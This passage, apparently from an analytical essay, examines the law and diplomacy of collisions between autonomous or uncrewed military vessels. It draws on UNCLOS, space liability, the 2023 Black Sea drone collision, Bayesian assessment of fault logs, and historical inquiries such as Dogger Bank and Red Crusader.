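Lawyers who favour a standard of reasonable care for autonomous weapons argue that a state should not be in breach over an honest mistake that it took proper steps to avoid. State practice offers some support for this view. After a US warship mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down in 1988, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not breach international law, and several other states seemed to agree. Under a care standard, engineers also know what they have to do: use good training data, test under realistic conditions, have friendly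 hackers attack the system and try it against other autonomous craft. The standard rises as the technology spreads, because a navy can now hardly claim to be surprised when it meets a rival's uncrewed boat.

Other scholars have proposed strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, although states have not adopted it. If nobody can fully predict what a machine will do, the state that chose to use it should bear the risk, rather than the state it injures. Unequal access to evidence also supports strict liability for collisions. State A has all the test records and State B may have only a radar track, so if liability depended on whether State A had taken enough care, State B would need its rival's records to prove its claim.

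It is therefore better to hold a state responsible for any breach involving vessels it runs itself, and to require only due diligence for private vessels under its flag. The first rule has one serious drawback, which is that a state that must pay however careful it was has more reason to deny that an unmarked boat was its own.

Legal duties can also arise before a boat is launched. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* examines a state's failure to ensure, when developing or buying an AI system, that it will comply with international law. State B could then challenge the choice of vessel A's reaction time as well as its late turn, though it would first need to learn what the setting was.

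### Whether a boat without a crew can be a warship

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears the marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed boat can easily carry a flag, but lawyers disagree about whether it can meet the command and crew requirements.

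*From technology to law*, an article about armed sea drones, accepts that an uncrewed craft can be a ship and that an officer ashore can command it, but argues that a "manned" ship must have people on board. States banned privateering, the licensing of private ships to raid enemy trade, in 1856. In 1907 they set conditions for converting merchant ships into warships, including a disciplined crew, and the modern definition of a warship grew out of these rules. On this view, a boat that makes all its own decisions fails both the crew and the command requirements, because it has nobody on board and software cannot hold an officer's commission.

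By contrast, the US Navy's legal handbook states that the commander and crew need not be "physically on board". The *Newport Manual* of 2025, a guide to the law of naval warfare, takes the same position and includes autonomous vessels, although it classes the explosive boats used in the Black Sea as weapons. Foley's *Command, Crew, and Code* (2026) also defends immunity for autonomous warships.

The American reading is persuasive for a remotely operated boat. Article 29 does not contain the words "on board", and sailors at a console ashore can be under naval discipline. The reading is harder to apply to a boat that nobody is watching, because it is unclear what its "crew" would be doing.

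A sea drone does not have to be a warship to have immunity. UNCLOS also grants immunity to other government ships on non-commercial service, and even *From technology to law* accepts that a sea drone might qualify on that ground. A more basic difficulty is whether a small craft is a ship at all. Liliansa (2025) points out in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle* that UNCLOS defines "warship" but not "ship", and does not explain how "vessels" relate to "underwater vehicles".

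Warship status matters more in other ways. In wartime, only warships may exercise certain rights, such as stopping and searching merchant ships. An attack on a warship may also count as an armed attack on its state, which would permit force in self-defence. Any ship, warship or not, has a right of passage through another state's territorial sea, the belt of up to 12 nautical miles along its coast. Vessel B would not have that right if it were merely a weapon.

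Immunity keeps vessel B out of State A's courts, but State B is still responsible for what the vessel does. Under Article 31 of UNCLOS, a flag state is responsible for loss or damage to a coastal state when the flag state's warship or other government ship breaks international rules or the coastal state's laws on passage through its territorial sea. State A would like to use that article, but it would first have to persuade a tribunal that the water was part of its territorial sea.

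### The seizures of 2016 and 2022

On 15 December 2016 the US survey ship *Bowditch* was recovering two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Cronk reports in *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* that a Chinese submarine rescue ship sent out a small boat and took one of them. The United States protested, and four days later a Chinese naval ship handed the glider to the destroyer *Mustin* near the same place.

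The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) claims that the glider was a "sovereign immune vessel" that had just completed a programmed military survey in international waters, and that China seized it unlawfully. A U.S. official also said it had clear markings in English, according to Reuters' *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016).

China's defence ministry said a naval lifeboat had found an unidentified device and examined it to protect passing ships and their crews, according to SHINE's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner*. Once the crew knew the device was American, China decided to return it. DW's *China to return drone to United States* reports that the ministry also complained about frequent US military reconnaissance in what it regards as Chinese waters. Wei and Shi found that analysts in China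 considered the seizure within Beijing's rights. In Huang's *China and US ‘need rules’ for underwater drone clashes*, Yan Yan, a maritime law expert at a Chinese government think tank, said underwater drones were in a legal grey area.

Neither government's argument is complete. China's safety explanation might justify looking at an unknown object, but the *Bowditch* was trying to recover this one, so its ownership should have been fairly clear. If a glider is a "vessel" for the purpose of immunity, as the American position holds, a rival can ask why it is not also a vessel under the collision regulations, with a duty to keep a lookout. Schmitt and Goddard note that the glider's quick and peaceful return left interesting legal questions behind, but no court examined them.

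Iran took three US-operated Saildrone Explorers in 2022. These are wind-powered boats about 23 feet long that carry cameras and other sensors. In late August, a Revolutionary Guards ship towed one in the Persian Gulf and released it about four hours later, after a US patrol ship and helicopter had arrived. On 1 September, an Iranian naval ship picked up two more in the Red Sea and kept them overnight.

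Iran said the boats were abandoned in shipping lanes and endangered traffic. The US Navy described the first boat as US government property and said its forces would keep operating wherever international law allowed. Iran's claim that the boats were abandoned was the weakest part of its case, since a boat with no crew may still have an owner and an operator. The danger to shipping was a better argument, but it would normally justify warning other ships and calling the operator, and it does not explain why the crew needed to haul two boats on board and keep them until morning.

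### Who may judge

On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish ship *Boz-Kourt* in the Aegean, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch and the *Boz-Kourt*'s captain. France objected that only France, as the flag state, could try the officer for a collision on the high seas. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split six to six, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court found no rule that prohibited the prosecution and reasoned that the harm had occurred on a Turkish ship, which it treated like Turkish territory.

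States later reversed that result by treaty. After a collision on the high seas, Article 97 of UNCLOS allows only the flag state or the accused person's state of nationality to bring criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". That phrase probably covers a remote operator but not a programmer who left the supplier two years earlier.

Article 97 also prohibits every state except the flag state from arresting or detaining the ship, "even as a measure of investigation", so State A could not keep vessel B to copy its memory. The article covers the high seas and, through another provision, the exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. If State A insisted that the collision had happened in its territorial sea, Article 97 would not apply, but vessel B would still have immunity as a government ship.

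State B could still sue State A before an international tribunal. UNCLOS provides for compulsory settlement of disputes, but Article 298 lets a state opt out for disputes about "military activities", including those of government ships and aircraft on non-commercial service. Russia opted out when it joined in 1997, and China did so in 2006. The United States has never joined UNCLOS, although it accepts many of its provisions as customary law, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*. American officials have long planned to use the same exclusion if it joins. None of the three accepts the general compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice either. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, during the *Nicaragua* case.

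The boundary of the exclusion is uncertain. The tribunal in the Philippine case ruled on the near-collisions at Scarborough Shoal because they involved Chinese law enforcement ships in a territorial sea, but it declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese ships confronted a Philippine military detachment. China took no part in the case and rejects the award. In 2018 Russia fired on and captured three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered their release in 2019, after provisionally treating the incident as closer to law enforcement than to military activity. In 2022 the arbitrators hearing the full case held that part of the confrontation was a military activity.

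State A may therefore be able to keep the case away from a tribunal by calling vessel A's patrol a military activity. Calling it policing strengthens the state's claim to the water but makes a lawsuit more likely.

### How space law divides the risk

The 1972 Space Liability Convention covers machines that usually have no crew, and it sets two standards of liability. A state that launches an object, or has it launched, is absolutely liable for damage on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault. For damage to another state's object in space, the launching state is liable only if the damage was due to its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible, and the convention does not define "fault".

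The first standard has had one significant test. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

Treating the two situations differently makes sense because people on the ground have not chosen to take part in spaceflight and cannot dodge a falling satellite, whereas satellite operators expose each other to similar risks. Rival navies could divide the risk in the same way. A state would pay for any harm its uncrewed craft caused to a fishing crew, while liability for a collision between two uncrewed craft would depend on fault. The space convention frees a launching state from absolute liability to the extent that the claimant caused the damage intentionally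 or through gross negligence. The International Law Commission drew on that provision for Article 39 but did not require the negligence to be gross.

The second standard has proved much harder to use. On 10 February 2009 Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, nearly 800 kilometres above Siberia. The collision, at more than 11 kilometres per second, produced about 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Russia could argue that its satellite was unable to steer and that the company should have moved its working one. The American side could answer that Russia had left a dead satellite in a busy orbit and that the available forecasts were too imprecise to act on. No traffic rules existed to settle the dispute, and neither government made a claim under the convention. A Russian rocket had also launched Iridium 33, which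 arguably made Russia a launching state for both satellites.

State A and State B are better off in this respect because the collision regulations give "fault" a definite meaning. But the law of the sea is weaker than space law on private craft. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for its companies' activities in space, so a claimant does not need to prove that the government directed them.

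China relied on that rule in December 2021, when it complained to the United Nations about satellites from Starlink, the American company SpaceX's internet network. It said its crewed space station had moved to avoid them in July and October, and that in October the satellite had kept manoeuvring and China could not tell what it would do next. The United States replied in January 2022 that its own tracking had shown no significant risk of collision in either case, and that it knew of no attempt by China to raise the matter beforehand.

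## Telling an accident from a deliberate act

A tribunal could hold State B responsible for vessel B's turn to port without learning why the boat turned. State A's government still wants to know why, because the reason affects what the next boat is likely to do.

### Four explanations for one turn

| Explanation | What it means | How it could produce B's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Equipment or software fails to do what its designers intended | A steering fault swings the boat onto a new heading |
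| Unforeseen programmed behaviour | The software does what its programmers wrote, in a situation they did not think about | B reaches a waypoint and starts the next leg of its patrol with A in the way |
| Probe | Someone sends the vessel close to see how the other side reacts, without wanting contact | An operator plans to pass close behind A and record what A does |
| Attack | Someone means to damage the other vessel | An operator or a program steers B to hit A |

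State A's radar measures B's position every few seconds, and a computer calculates B's course and speed from those positions. In all four cases the screen shows B heading west at 16 knots, turning 20 degrees to port at a range of one mile, and running straight until it hits A 2.3 minutes later.

The track fits a probe well. If A had held its course, B's turn would have taken it about 0.2 miles behind A, so an operator may have planned a close pass that A's late turn ruined. An attack is harder to fit because the vessels were already on a collision course, and an attacker who expected A to hold its course could have hit it by doing nothing. B's turn makes sense as an attack only if State B expected A to turn when it did, perhaps after watching A give way on earlier nights. A good radar track would normally show an attacker correcting its course as the target moved, but A and B turned at the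 same moment onto courses that met, so an attacker would have had nothing to correct.

### The Black Sea collision of March 2023

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance drone, over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), the fighters flew in front of the drone and dumped fuel on it several times. At about 7.03 am Central European Time, one of them struck its propeller, and American forces had to bring the drone down in the sea. A US Air Force official counted 19 close passes before the collision, according to news reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *Russian Jet Strikes U.S. Drone Over Black Sea* (2023).

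Russia denied any contact. Its defence ministry's statement, reproduced in SeaWaves' *Russia denies shooting down MQ-9 over the Black Sea*, blamed "sharp maneuvering" by the drone. The ministry said the drone lost control at around 9.30 Moscow time and hit the water. The United States put the strike at 9.03 Moscow time, but the two times do not necessarily conflict, because the drone may have flown on for a while with a damaged propeller.

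Moscow also complained that the drone had no transponder signal and had entered airspace Russia had restricted for its war in Ukraine. The Christian Science Monitor's *US drone-Russian jet collision swirls in debate. What happened?* notes that no country can impose such limits outside its borders. As with A and B, the two governments were also arguing about who was allowed to be there.

Two days later the United States released 42 seconds of footage from the drone's camera, edited for length but with the events in order. U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release* (2023) describes a fighter approaching the drone from behind, releasing fuel and passing over it. The propeller is undamaged afterwards. On a second pass a fighter comes even closer, and the camera feed cuts out for about 60 seconds. When the picture returns, one propeller blade is damaged.

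The footage makes the Russian denial hard to believe, because it shows the blade intact before the second pass and damaged after it. It does not show the contact itself, and even an unbroken recording might not have shown what the pilot intended.

American officials gave different accounts of whether the collision was deliberate. The Air Force first said the incident showed "a lack of competence", which suggests a mistake. The next day General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, said that the intercept and the aggressive behaviour were intentional, but that he was "not sure yet" about the physical contact, according to the transcript in Rev's *Defense Secretary Austin and Gen. Milley Hold News Briefing* (2023). Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, told CNN that the consistent pattern of harassment suggested approval at a senior level, according to KTVZ, a local broadcaster.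 All three could be right if the pilots had orders to harass the drone and one of them misjudged his last pass and hit it by accident.

The crisis ended without fighting. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone on 15 March, for the first time since October, and Milley also spoke to his Russian counterpart. Milley declined to call the collision an act of war and said the United States should investigate it and "move on from there". The wreck had probably sunk in 4,000 to 5,000 feet of water. The United States had no ships in the Black Sea, and a senior Russian official said Russia would try to recover the wreck. American drones kept flying, and in August, according to the Russian statement in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s Defence Ministry intercepts US drone over Black Sea waters* (2023), a Russian fighter flew to meet another MQ-9 over the Black Sea and the drone turned away.

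### Whether autonomy blurs signals

The Russian fighter had a pilot, whose superiors could at least ask him what he had intended. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argue that autonomous craft make intentions harder to read.

Governments use warships and aircraft to send messages. For example, a government can show resolve without starting a fight by sending a ship close to a rival's and then turning it away. The message works only if the rival believes that somebody chose the manoeuvre. Without malfunctioning, an autonomous craft's software may do something no commander would have wanted, because commanders cannot foresee every situation. If the radio link is down, they cannot call the craft back. The rival sees the behaviour but does not know whether the craft is obeying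 an order, applying a rule that no longer makes sense or suffering a fault.

Horowitz and Scharre wrote that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but the best AI models now can. Steering programs like those described earlier, though, work from fixed thresholds. A more capable program would not help State A much, because State A could not see how the program had interpreted its orders.

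Horowitz and Scharre also accept that the problem is old, because governments often cannot tell whether a rival's crew is acting on orders. Autonomy adds the possibility that nobody decided anything, which makes every innocent explanation more believable, including false ones. It also widens the gap between what the owner and the rival can find out, because only State B could replay the encounter on vessel B's software.

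In a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), players changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, presumably because a state that hands control to a machine looks less likely to back down. At sea, however, a rival would have trouble telling how autonomous a system was. The speed of the systems in the game also led to escalation that the players had not intended. One exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

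### Whether uncrewed losses steady a crisis

Misread signals matter less if governments do not retaliate over lost machines. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) with 28 people who had military experience. He split them at random into seven teams, each acting as a US military planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft, and the teams had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams lost a Predator drone, while the other three lost a crewed aircraft and the four people on board. The scenario was otherwise the same for all teams.

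None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force. The three other teams all recommended military strikes.

Lin-Greenberg cautions that there were too few games for statistical inference. Still, if the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three teams that favoured strikes would all have been given the crewed scenario in only one of the 35 possible ways of assigning teams to scenarios. He also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

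Real cases are consistent with this. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that "we had nobody in the drone", and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

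A larger survey shows a drawback. In 2016, CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* asked 259 Americans about a territorial dispute involving their country or a close ally. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

| Action | Approve if it is a drone | Approve if it is crewed |
|---|---|---|
| Send our aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | about 42% |
| Shoot down the other side's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
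| After losing our aircraft, shoot down the next military plane they send, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

People were less willing to retaliate for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft, but more willing to send drones and to shoot them down. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard because lower-risk confrontations become more frequent, though they are usually less intense.

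If these percentages were, very roughly, the chances of a government acting, a drone flight over the disputed area would lead to a shootdown followed by retaliation 17% of the time (0.72 × 0.23), compared with 29% for a crewed flight (0.45 × 0.64). Each drone flight would be safer, but drones would cause more of these incidents overall if they flew more than about 1.7 times as often as crewed aircraft. Navies that buy small boats by the hundred could easily exceed that ratio.

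CNAS also surveyed 263 people in India, who were much more willing than the American public to retaliate over a drone. The difference between their responses to drones and crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. Across the whole survey, which also included 656 people recruited as experts, those with military service were more willing than others to retaliate over a drone. Lin-Greenberg adds that repeated losses could wear down a state's restraint.

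In all these experiments, the participants knew that the other side had fired on purpose, so the results do not directly test Horowitz and Scharre's argument. They are still reassuring, because a government that holds back after an attack it knows was deliberate should also hold back after a collision that may have been an accident. But Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to consider that nobody had died. If State A had programmed its other boats to respond to a collision immediately, nobody would have that time. The RAND game is therefore a better guide to encounters in which machines react to each other, while Lin-Greenberg's is more useful for predicting what governments do once they have had time to deliberate.

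### The incentive to plead malfunction

State B has good reasons to say that vessel B broke down, whatever really happened. State B can use this claim to deny an attack, and it gives State A's government an excuse not to retaliate. State A may accept the claim even if it doubts it, because it also wants to avoid a fight. An honest government and a dishonest one would say the same thing, so the statement alone is almost worthless as evidence.

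Some governments would rather not admit a failure. The US Air Force blamed the Black Sea collision on incompetence, which left Russia room to call it a mistake, but Russia denied the contact instead. A navy that has advertised its boats as reliable may also be reluctant to admit that one failed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a later and more optimistic article by Horowitz, points out that "militaries want their systems to work". The more carefully State B tests its boats, the rarer real malfunctions should be and the less convincing a claim of malfunction becomes.

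State A can learn more from what State B does after the collision. If State B believes that its software steered a boat into another vessel, it should keep boats with the same software in port until engineers have fixed it. A state that was lying about a malfunction would have to give up patrols unnecessarily to do the same. If the same boats are back the following night, State A has reason to doubt the explanation. Repetition matters too, because reported malfunctions that happen only near a rival's vessels are probably not genuine.

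In *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the retired US Navy submarine officer Thomas Shugart proposes that states agree on a way to announce that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. An announcement ten minutes before a collision would be more convincing than one the next morning, and it would give the other vessel time to get away. A state planning an attack could make a false announcement as cover, but that would also warn its target.

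### What a fault log is worth

State B might support its claim that the collision was an accident with a log showing a steering fault. State A can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability as evidence arrives, to work out how much the log should change its estimate that the collision was deliberate. The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has enough cases to measure them.

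If State A starts by assuming a 10% chance of intent, it should expect 100 of every 1,000 collisions like this one to be deliberate and 900 to be accidents. A turn like B's occurs in 60 of the deliberate collisions (60%) and 90 of the accidents (10%). After seeing the turn, State A should therefore put the chance of intent at 60 out of 150, or 40%.

Now suppose State B produces the log. Assume an honest state can do so 90% of the time and a dishonest one can fake it 50% of the time. That leaves 81 accidents and 30 deliberate cases, so the chance that the act was deliberate falls to 30 out of 111, or 27%. If faking succeeds only 5% of the time, 3 deliberate cases remain and the chance falls to about 4%. Most of the log's value therefore depends on how hard it is to fake, and engineers can make it harder to fake by making later changes detectable.

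The starting assumption matters as much. A government that already thinks its rival is hostile might begin at 50%.

| What State A knows | Chance of intent, starting at 10% | Chance of intent, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| B made the turn | 40% | 86% |
| State B also produced a log it could fake half the time | 27% | 77% |
| State B also produced a log it could fake 5% of the time | 4% | 25% |

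With the weak log, a trusting government would conclude that the collision was probably an accident, a suspicious government would conclude that it was probably deliberate, and both would have reasoned correctly. With the strong log, both would put the probability that it was deliberate below 50%.

A missing log can also be evidence. If honest states released their logs 90% of the time and logs were hard to fake, State B's failure to release one would raise the trusting government's estimate that the collision was deliberate from 40% to 86%. But navies have innocent reasons for secrecy. If honest states released their logs only 30% of the time, the estimate would rise to just 48%.

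A fault log also helps only if there was a fault. If B turned because it had reached a waypoint, its software worked as written, so the log would show nothing wrong, just as it might after a deliberate turn. To tell the two apart, State A would need to know the boat's assigned route and when it was set. State B would probably be less willing to share that than a record of a broken rudder.

### Making states pay whatever they intended

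If a state must pay for any breach by a vessel it runs, State A can recover its losses without proving what anyone in State B was thinking, and State B has a reason to find bugs before its vessels leave port.

Intent can still matter when a court divides the blame. With A 60% to blame, State B pays State A $1.6 million. If a court found that B had rammed A on purpose and put all the blame on State B, the payment would be $10 million, so State B would still have an $8.4 million incentive to hide its intentions. The two states could agree to ignore intent altogether, but then a deliberate collision would cost State B no more than an accident. Including the $4 million damage to its own boat, State B would lose $5.6 million, which a navy might consider a reasonable price for frightening off a rival's patrols.

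State A also has to decide how to respond to the next boat, whether or not it receives compensation. If B had a software fault, State A should keep its distance and press State B to fix it. If B attacked, State A may want to send an escort, and it may claim a right to defend itself. A claim for damages could take years to settle, but State A's navy has to choose before its next patrol.

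## Who investigates, and what disputed inquiries achieved

An investigation into the collision between A and B could settle the claim for damages and identify what both navies need to fix. But the international rules on accident investigation mostly cover merchant ships and civil aircraft, and the one procedure written for governments in dispute depends on their consent.

### Who can investigate

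A navy can investigate its own vessel at once, under its own law, and decide what to publish. Some countries have civilians investigate, as when the National Transportation Safety Board investigated the *Fitzgerald* collision. State A and State B would probably each hold a national inquiry, but neither would have much reason to believe the other's.

Article 94(7) of UNCLOS requires a state to hold an inquiry when a ship under its flag is involved in an accident on the high seas that kills or seriously injures another state's nationals or seriously damages another state's ships. Each state must cooperate in any inquiry the other holds. The paragraph makes no exception for warships, so State A arguably has to investigate the damage to vessel B. But the paragraph does not require State A to publish anything, and State A could reply that the collision happened in its own territorial sea.

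IMO's *Casualty Investigation Code* (2008) gives merchant shipping a fuller procedure. Governments adopted it in May 2008 and made it mandatory from 1 January 2010 through SOLAS, which excludes warships. States must investigate every "very serious" casualty, meaning one that involves a death, the total loss of a ship or severe harm to the environment. Nobody died when A and B collided and neither boat was a total loss, so the duty might not apply even if both were merchant ships.

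Merchant ship investigations often have problems too. IUMI, the international association of marine insurers, warns in *Casualty Investigations* (2026) that without accurate and timely reports, safety improvements may come too late or not at all. It wants a public system that shows each investigation's progress, with fixed periods for updates. IMO's safety committee has begun a review of the code.

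The best-known model is in aviation, where Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main civil aviation treaty, sets out how states investigate accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, maintains the annex. ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) states that the sole objective of a safety investigation is prevention, not assigning blame or liability. It also covers accidents on the high seas and in areas of undetermined sovereignty, which would suit contested waters well.

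The investigating state should produce a preliminary report within 30 days, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. A state with a special interest, typically because its citizens died, may send experts to visit the scene and see the facts the investigators release. ICAO's model law for national investigators, the *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation Authority Act* (2013), includes uncrewed aircraft in its definition of an accident. But the Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft, so a collision between two military drones falls outside its Annex 13.

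Safety investigations are kept separate from blame because people speak more freely when their answers will not be used against them. The separation is never complete, though. Under an older IMO text, the *Code for the Investigation of Marine Casualties and Incidents*, investigators should report causes fully even if readers may infer fault from them. If a safety investigation found that vessel A turned at a range of one mile, any lawyer could use that finding to show that A broke Rule 16.

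Governments that disagree about facts can also set up a joint commission of inquiry. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 established a procedure for this, which does not exclude military craft. Under the *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, the two states sign an agreement that defines the facts to examine and the commission's powers. Unless they choose another method, each state appoints two commissioners, only one of whom may be its own national, and the four choose a fifth to preside. The commission hears witnesses separately, deliberates in private, decides by majority and reads out its report at a public sitting. The report is "limited to a statement of facts", and each state is free to decide how to respond to it.

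The convention lets a reluctant state refuse an inquiry or withhold evidence from it. Article 9 recommends inquiries only for disputes that involve "neither honour nor vital interests", so State A could refuse one by calling its claim to the water a vital interest. Article 23 requires the parties to supply evidence only "as fully as they may think possible", so State B could take part in the inquiry without disclosing vessel B's planned route.

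### Dogger Bank, 1904–05

In October 1904 Russia was at war with Japan, and its Baltic fleet was crossing the North Sea on its way to the Far East. Russian agents had reported that torpedo boats might attack it at night. At about 1 am on 22 October, the last division of the fleet met some thirty British trawlers near the Dogger Bank and fired for ten to twelve minutes. The gunners killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler and damaged five more. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the *Aurora*.

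France suggested a commission under the 1899 Hague rules, and Britain and Russia signed the agreement on 25 November. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* lists the members as five admirals, from Britain, Russia, the United States, France and Austria. The two governments asked them to establish the facts and to determine responsibility and "the degree of blame".

In *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, Choate (1905), the US ambassador in London, sent Washington the commissioners' detailed account of the night. A Russian transport had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish ship and other vessels, and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". The fleet's commander, Admiral Rozhdestvensky, calculated that the torpedo boats might reach him at about one in the morning. Near that time, his officers saw a green rocket, the trawlers'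 usual signal for a change of direction. Lookouts then spotted a vessel without visible lights and took it for a torpedo boat. The commissioners suspected it was the *Aurora*.

Both sides supplied evidence. The fishermen's accounts agreed that their boats had carried the proper lights, and the commissioners also had Rozhdestvensky's report and the observations of a British steamer captain who had watched the fleet go by. Another Russian admiral had passed the same trawlers shortly before, shone a searchlight on the nearest and sailed on. His conduct was a useful comparison because he was in the same fleet and under the same warnings that night. But the commissioners lacked the information to explain why the ships had kept firing to port.

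All five commissioners agreed that the fishing boats had done nothing hostile. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats, that opening fire was "not justifiable" and that Admiral Rozhdestvensky was responsible. The Russian commissioner maintained that suspicious vessels had provoked the firing. The commissioners ended their report by stating that none of this discredited the admiral's military qualities or his humanity. Russia accepted the report and paid about $300,000.

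The commissioners bargained over that ending. According to *The North Sea Outrage*, a newspaper account from the time, the British commissioner wanted the report to state that Rozhdestvensky "had no right to fire", and his Russian colleague threatened not to sign. The French admiral persuaded the British and American members to give way. Gisborne Times' *North Sea Commission* (1905) quotes a complaint that the commissioners had designed the result to end the business quietly, but The Spectator (1905) saw no attempt to evade inconvenient facts. Both descriptions fit the text, which holds a named officer responsible but spares his government humiliation.

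### The *Red Crusader*, 1961–62

On 29 May 1961 the Danish frigate *Niels Ebbesen* arrested the Aberdeen trawler *Red Crusader* near the Faroe Islands for fishing inside an agreed limit. The frigate put a lieutenant and a signalman on board the trawler and ordered the skipper to sail to a Faroese port. A few hours later the skipper locked up the two Danes and tried to escape. The frigate opened fire and hit the trawler.

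The British minister Edward Heath told Parliament that a commission would inquire into the facts and that the government could form a judgement once it had them (Hansard, 1961). Denmark and Britain did not set up the commission until 15 November because, a colleague of Heath's explained, it took time to find qualified people willing to serve (Hansard, 1961). The members were a Belgian professor of law, the legal adviser to the French foreign ministry and a Dutch inspector of shipping. Unlike the Dogger Bank commission, the panel included no nationals of the parties.

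The commission's report of March 1962 found fault on both sides, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident*. Radar ranges and bearings put the trawler inside the limit from 9.00 to 9.14 pm. It had broken the rules there by not stowing its fishing gear, but nobody had proved that it was fishing. The skipper had escaped from a genuine arrest and locked up the boarding party. The commissioners held that none of this justified "such violent action" by the frigate's captain, who should have tried other means. Hansard (1962) records their findings that the frigate had fired solid shot without warning and endangered the lives of those on board the trawler.

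Britain had agreed in advance to treat the findings as final, and Heath confirmed in Hansard (1962) that it had done so. The two governments jointly published the report within a week. They later settled by waiving all claims against each other, according to Hansard's *Scottish Trawler Red Crusader Incident*. The trawler's owners dropped their demand for compensation, the skipper could enter Danish waters again without fear of arrest, and each government kept its own view of the law.

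Under a waiver of this kind, each side bears its own loss. If State A and State B agreed to one, State A would give up the $1.6 million it could expect from a 60 to 40 split, so it would probably agree only if its own records were embarrassing.

### Korean Air Lines flight 007, 1983 and 1993

On 31 August 1983, a Korean Boeing 747 left Anchorage for Seoul with 269 people on board. It drifted steadily north of its route for more than five hours and crossed Soviet territory at Kamchatka and again at Sakhalin. A Soviet fighter pilot then fired two missiles. At least one hit, and nobody survived. According to ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions*, the ground controllers who ordered the attack assumed that the aircraft was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane.

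ICAO could investigate because the aircraft shot down was a civil one, even though a military aircraft had attacked it. Its investigators reported within months, but they had to test theories about the aircraft's course without the best evidence, the cockpit voice recording and the flight data. Soviet divers had recovered both flight recorders from the seabed in the two months after the attack, and the Soviet government did not admit it.

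The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. In December 1992 ICAO's governing council decided to complete the old inquiry (*Report of the Completion of the Fact-Finding Investigation*, ICAO, 1993) and asked everyone involved to hand over what they had, including the original tapes. Russia delivered the tapes in January 1993. Oberg describes technicians at the French accident investigation bureau playing the cockpit tape and hearing the crew yawn and chat about long flights. A crew that knew it was flying over Soviet territory would probably not have talked this way, and the investigators found no evidence that the pilots ever noticed their mistake.

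The second report set out what each side had done but did not assign liability. The crew had flown far off course, and Soviet controllers had directed an attack on an aircraft that they had only assumed to be military. ICAO notes that six governments, including those of Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan, contributed money or other help. The Soviet government had long since refused to pay compensation.

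Even the first inquiry had some effect. According to ICAO, member states amended several annexes' rules on intercepting civil aircraft after 1983. They could do this because it was clear without the tapes that fighters and airliners needed better ways to identify and signal each other.

### The EP-3 near Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter and a US Navy EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided about 70 miles off Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The American plane fell 5,000 to 8,000 feet before its crew regained control and made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. Chinese authorities detained all 24 people on board for 11 days.

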